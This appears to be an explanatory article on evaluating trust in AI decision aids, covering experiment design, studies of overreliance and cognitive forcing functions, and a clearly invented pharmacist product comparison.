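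The same reasoning applies to clarity. Suppose single recommendations made choices feel clearer and raised trust by half a point, while ratings of ease and estimates of accuracy stayed the same. That would be good evidence that the trust rating depended partly on how the aid presented its advice, not just on how often people thought it was right. It would not show whether clarity produced the extra trust or whether people prefer an aid that gives one definite answer.

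### Telling people that the cases are easy

A further test could show whether people misread ease as trust. The researchers recruit another 180 people for the easy cases and tell them before they start, "These cases are routine. People working without the aid get about 95% of them right." The original participants with easy cases read a message of the same length about the screen layout. People who know why the work feels easy should be less inclined to credit the aid for it.

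In the invented results, trust averages 5.1 on easy cases and 4.0 on hard ones. If the message lowered trust on easy cases to 4.4, the gap would shrink from 1.1 points to 0.4, as the misreading explanation predicts. If trust on easy cases stayed at 5.1, that explanation would look weaker, provided that participants had read and believed the message. A question at the end about how other people do on these cases would check whether they had.

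Trust could also fall for a more sensible reason. Someone who learns that the cases are routine may be less impressed that the aid gets them right. To test for this, the researchers can ask participants how many of 100 difficult cases the aid would get right. If the message lowers that estimate, participants have probably changed their minds about what the aid's record shows. If the message lowers trust but neither accuracy estimate, misread ease is the better explanation.

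The message might also make people less careful from the start. A separate group could read it after the 30th case, just before the final questions. Their experience of the task would then be the same as that of people who never saw the message, but the test could only use ratings from the end of the session. Telling some people with hard cases that the cases are hard would also help. If they had been blaming the aid for their difficulty, their trust should rise, which would be difficult to explain if any warning made people suspicious.

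### Published guidance on trust experiments

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers, only 22 of which defined trust. They drew up 16 guidelines for studying trust, which include defining it and building the parts of the definition into the experiment.

One of those parts is vulnerability, so participants need something to lose, but in twelve of the studies they had nothing at stake. *On the Way to Improving Experimental Protocols to Evaluate Users' Trust*, a shorter paper by the same researchers from the same year, warns that ratings from a task without realistic consequences probably reflect confidence rather than trust. The proposed experiment could pay a bonus for each correct decision and deduct money for each wrong one. But people with easy cases would then earn more, and might rate the aid generously because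 they were pleased. Basing each person's pay on how well they did compared with others whose cases were equally difficult would reduce this problem.

Trust also requires positive expectations. Vereschak and colleagues report that 60% to 70% accuracy is a common threshold, below which a study is more likely to measure distrust, though they expect the threshold to depend on the setting. The weaker aid in the proposal is therefore right 70% of the time. The researchers can tell participants that the aid was designed for this kind of case and sometimes makes mistakes. They shouldn't announce its accuracy, because participants could repeat the figure when they estimate its reliability.

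An early mistake can have a lasting effect on trust, and people can give too much weight to a late one when they look back. The better aid should therefore make one error in each run of ten cases and the weaker aid three, with no errors in the first two or last two cases of the session.

The proposal measures in-task trust with a single question, although the guidelines by Vereschak and colleagues recommend established questionnaires, because a full questionnaire after every case would be too long. Adding one at the end, after the reliability estimate, would show whether ease affects its scores in the same way as it affects answers to the single question.

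### A cheaper version

The median study in that review had 48 participants, so many teams could not run an experiment with 360. A small team can still vary only the difficulty of the task and check whether trust scores change.

1. Collect past cases with known answers. Ask a few colleagues who won't take part in the test to answer them without the aid, and to say how easy each one felt.
2. Choose 20 easy cases and 20 hard ones, making sure that the aid was right on 18 of each.
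3. Have each user work through both sets with the aid. Half of the users should start with the easy set.
4. After each set, ask how easy the cases were, how much the user trusted the aid's advice on them, and how many of 100 similar cases it would get right.
5. Compare each user's two sets of answers.

This version leaves out clarity. It also doesn't vary the aid's accuracy, so the team can't tell whether trust responds to a more accurate aid. Users know they are rating the same aid twice, and may try to be consistent. With 24 users, and a standard deviation of 1.2 points in how much their trust changes between sets, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.7 points. They would probably detect a rise like the 1.1 points in the invented results, but could easily miss one of 0.3.

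## What goes wrong when an AI decision aid is judged by its trust score?

A hospital choosing between two versions of a decision aid will probably let some pharmacists try both and ask how much they trust each, rather than run a controlled experiment. If one version gives a recommendation with three short reasons, and the other makes the pharmacist open the patient's latest blood test before she can confirm anything, she may say she trusts the first version more because it is quicker and leaves her feeling sure. She may also miss more of its errors, because nothing prompts her to look for them. If the hospital buys the version with the higher trust score, it could be choosing the one its staff check least.

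Several studies comparing people's ratings of an interface with the decisions they make when using it only partly support this worry.

### Trusting one explanation and catching errors with another

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) criticised researchers for testing explanations on proxy tasks, in which people predict an AI's answer instead of making a decision with its help. They also objected to using ratings of trust and preference instead of measuring decisions.

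The experiments used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people made their own decisions with its recommendations and explanations. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

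| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

All the differences except the one in the third row were statistically significant. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught fewer of its errors. A developer choosing by trust score would have picked the list. That would not have reduced overall accuracy much, because people made similar numbers of correct decisions with the two explanations when cases where the AI was right were included.

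In another comparison, trust was higher where decisions were better. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%).

The experiment does not show that people mistook ease for trust. Those who predicted the AI's answer found the similar meals less demanding than the lists and trusted them more, which fits that idea. But those who made decisions trusted the lists more, and the researchers did not ask them how demanding the explanations were. In a small follow-up in which people made decisions while thinking aloud, 10 of 11 found the similar meals easier to understand.

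### Making people think before they accept

A year later, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick acceptance and push the user to think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

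Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. Three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines the designs of each type.

| | Simple designs | Forcing designs | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice on what to remove | 64% | 48% | Yes |
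| Removed the right ingredient despite wrong advice | 8% | 27% | Yes |
| Removed the right ingredient, all cases | 56% | 57% | No |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| Found the task difficult (1 to 5) | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, however, people rated the forcing designs significantly worse only on complexity. Trust and preference were slightly lower, but chance could explain both differences, and people found the task equally difficult with either type of design.

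Trust did fall for some participants. Buçinca and colleagues divided people by their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those with a high need for cognition, the forcing designs lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 (p = 0.02) and preference from 3.75 to 3.44 (p = 0.03), but also reduced how often people followed wrong advice, from 77% to 57% (p = 0.004). Among the rest, trust was 3.93 with both types of design, and the drop in following wrong advice, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. A developer who tested the forcing designs on people with a high need for cognition might therefore have rejected them because of their trust ratings, even though they reduced overreliance in that group.

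People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, while those who found the task harder were better at spotting the right ingredient in those cases. These correlations could arise even if ease did not mislead the trusting participants, because deferring to the AI saves effort and catching its mistakes is a good reason to trust it less.

By making people think, the forcing designs also seem to have led them to reject some good advice as well as bad. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and in those cases people did 19 percentage points better with the forcing designs. That alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing ones.

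### Low ratings without better decisions

A design that users dislike isn't necessarily safer. The 2025 study *Engaging with AI*, in which seeing the AI's confidence raised ratings of its accuracy, compared six ways of supporting a choice between two meals for someone with diabetes. Only 18 users tried each design. They made 20 choices, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with the additional support.

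One design required people to enter how confident they were and how confident they thought the AI was. It scored 4.1 out of 7 for "ease and usefulness" and 4.2 for "trust and comfort", while the best-rated design scored 5.4 on both. It also did not significantly improve people's choices (p = 0.67), so it had no clear benefit to offset its low ratings.

A second design scored about as badly, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. According to the text, it was a set of questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect, but according to a table, it was a bar chart of past performance. Reflective questions would fit the idea that people dislike demanding designs, but the chart would not, because *Engaging with AI* ranks it among the designs with the least information to process.

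The questions behind the ease and trust scores also overlap. Two of the three questions for "ease and usefulness" were about whether people would like to use the system again, and one for "trust and comfort" was about how comfortable they would be relying on it. Someone who disliked the system would probably have rated it low on both.

People can rate a worse design more highly even when the better one takes no extra effort. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions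 reduced overreliance most without increasing cognitive load, but people rated the what-if questions as more helpful. Those ratings measured how helpful people found the questions, not how much they trusted the AI, so the study is only a parallel to the problem with trust scores.

### Good usability and unchecked work

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review literature. It drafts research questions, search terms and a report, and the user must approve its work at three checkpoints, each with a single confirmation. Sixty-three people, mainly from software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes.

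Participants rated the aid's usability at 3.78 out of five on average. Their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" averaged 3.02, the lowest score for any positively worded question. On that question, 19 people gave a one or two, 22 were neutral and 22 gave a four or five. So about a third reported high trust in unchecked output after 15 minutes, while 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually.

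People who expected CoSLR to save them more time tended to trust its unchecked output more (ρ = 0.30). General enthusiasm for AI could explain both, so the correlation does not show that a convenient system made people trusting. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether participants checked anything or measure how good the output was, so we can't tell whether the trust was excessive. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three already required. The study does show why a good usability score and a compulsory checkpoint don't establish that users check the work.

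People do not always trust a tool with good usability. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026), five experts from one organisation spent two weeks with a tool that draws business process diagrams from written descriptions. The tool scored 67.2 out of 100 for usability, just below the benchmark of 68 for chatbots, but only 48.8 for trust. The experts had the knowledge and time to find its errors, but five people are too few to generalise from.

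Even that trust score made the tool look more reliable than these experts found it, because it averaged eight statements, including one on efficiency (3.2 out of five) and one on whether the tool did better than a novice (3.8). The statement about being able to rely on correct results averaged 1.8, which is 20 on the same 100-point scale. A buyer who saw only the overall score would have missed this.

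### The case for easy and clear aids

Ease is valuable in itself. If a pharmacist handles 200 prescriptions a day, a 30-second wait before each recommendation would add 100 minutes to her work, and she might stop using the aid. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people may resist systems with forcing functions. Clarity is also valuable because a pharmacist who knows why she chose a drug can explain the choice to a doctor and notice when a later test result undermines it.

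The extra effort doesn't reliably help either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Spillner and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong advice when they had to answer first. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

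Following an aid more often can also produce better decisions, even if people check no better. With two options,

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b),

where q is the aid's accuracy, a is the share of right advice that users accept and b is the share of wrong advice they accept. Suppose the aid is right 75% of the time and a new interface raises both a and b by ten percentage points. Accuracy rises by 7.5 points from the extra right advice and falls by 2.5 from the extra wrong advice, a net gain of five points.

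*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI that was right 75% of the time. The interfaces in the experiment affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If an aid is accurate and its mistakes do little harm, a hospital could reasonably choose the version its staff question less. But the hospital would need to know it was making this trade-off, and it cannot learn that from a trust score.

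### What an evaluation should report

Reporting the following results separately would reveal such tradeoffs. The measures come from the studies above and from earlier ones, and nobody has tested them together.

| Result | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of users alone, the aid alone and both together | Does the aid improve decisions, and do users improve on the aid? |
| Share of right advice accepted and share of wrong advice accepted | Can users tell good advice from bad? |
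| Estimated reliability, beside the aid's actual accuracy | Do users know how often the aid is wrong? |
| Task ease and time per case | What does the aid cost its users in effort? |
| Decisional clarity | Do users know what they are choosing and why? |
| Trust | What is users' attitude to the aid? |

According to counts published in *Engaging with AI*, people working alone were right in 65% of 2,160 choices, and the AI was right in 78%. With the AI's help, but before any additional support, people were right in 68%. The AI helped slightly, but people would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

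In the same data, people were evidently poor at telling which advice to take. They ended up with the AI's answer in 80% of cases when it was right and 74% when it was wrong. Those who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 42% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. Overall, people's answers matched the AI's 78% of the time, which looks ideal if excessive reliance means accepting advice more often than the aid is right, one of the definitions that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists.

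Ratings still belong in the report. Jones and colleagues found that when people's judgements of an adviser differed from their behaviour, the judgements were generally more sensitive to the adviser's quality. In one experiment, people's estimates of how often human advisers were wrong reflected the advisers' records, but their reliability ratings and their use of the advice did not. This is a good reason to ask people to estimate the number of errors as well as give a rating.

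Evaluators should report every result separately for easy and hard cases. Harder tasks can make people rely on an aid less appropriately, as in the trip-planning experiment, and a single average could hide this. They can sort the cases by how often people get them right without the aid, as in the full experiment proposed earlier.

### An invented product comparison

Suppose the hospital tests two versions of the aid from the running example on past prescriptions with known answers. The summary version gives a recommendation and three reasons. The evidence version gives the same recommendation and reasons, but the pharmacist must open the latest test results before she can confirm. The hospital assigns 20 pharmacists at random to each version, and each handles 50 easy and 50 hard prescriptions.

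| | Summary, easy | Evidence, easy | Summary, hard | Evidence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone are right | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| The aid alone is right | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 98% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 25% | 90% | 60% |
| Pharmacists with the aid are right | 95.2% | 95.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Estimated correct answers out of 100 | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
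| Task ease (1 to 7) | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Decisional clarity (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Time per prescription | 20 seconds | 35 seconds | 40 seconds | 55 seconds |

The summary version has the higher average trust score, 5.8 to 5.1. But the pharmacists consider both versions about equally reliable, and they are right, because both give the same recommendations. The task is also easier and the choices clearer with the summary version, though these figures can't show that either caused the higher trust score.

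Pharmacists make better decisions with the evidence version, mainly on hard prescriptions. With the summary version, they accept 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations on hard cases and do slightly worse than the aid would alone. With the evidence version, they accept 60. On easy cases, they do about as well with either version as they would alone.

The trial gives good evidence that the evidence version helps pharmacists catch errors, but it does not establish whether they make more correct decisions overall. If we treat each decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the share of wrong advice that pharmacists accepted on hard cases runs from about 19 to 41 percentage points. For overall accuracy on those cases, the interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.8. Both intervals should be wider, because decisions by the same pharmacist tend to be alike.

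If the averages hold, the evidence version would prevent 21 mistakes per 1,000 hard prescriptions and add 250 minutes of work, or about 12 minutes for each mistake prevented. On 1,000 easy prescriptions, it would add the same 250 minutes but prevent only five mistakes. The hospital could therefore require the extra step only for drugs that pharmacists often get wrong. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially.

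The lower ratings still matter, because staff may avoid a version they find tiresome. If pharmacists skipped the evidence version on more than about 7% of hard prescriptions and decided those unaided, they would make more mistakes than if they always used the summary version. The hospital should therefore try the extra step on a few wards first and record how often staff bypass the aid.
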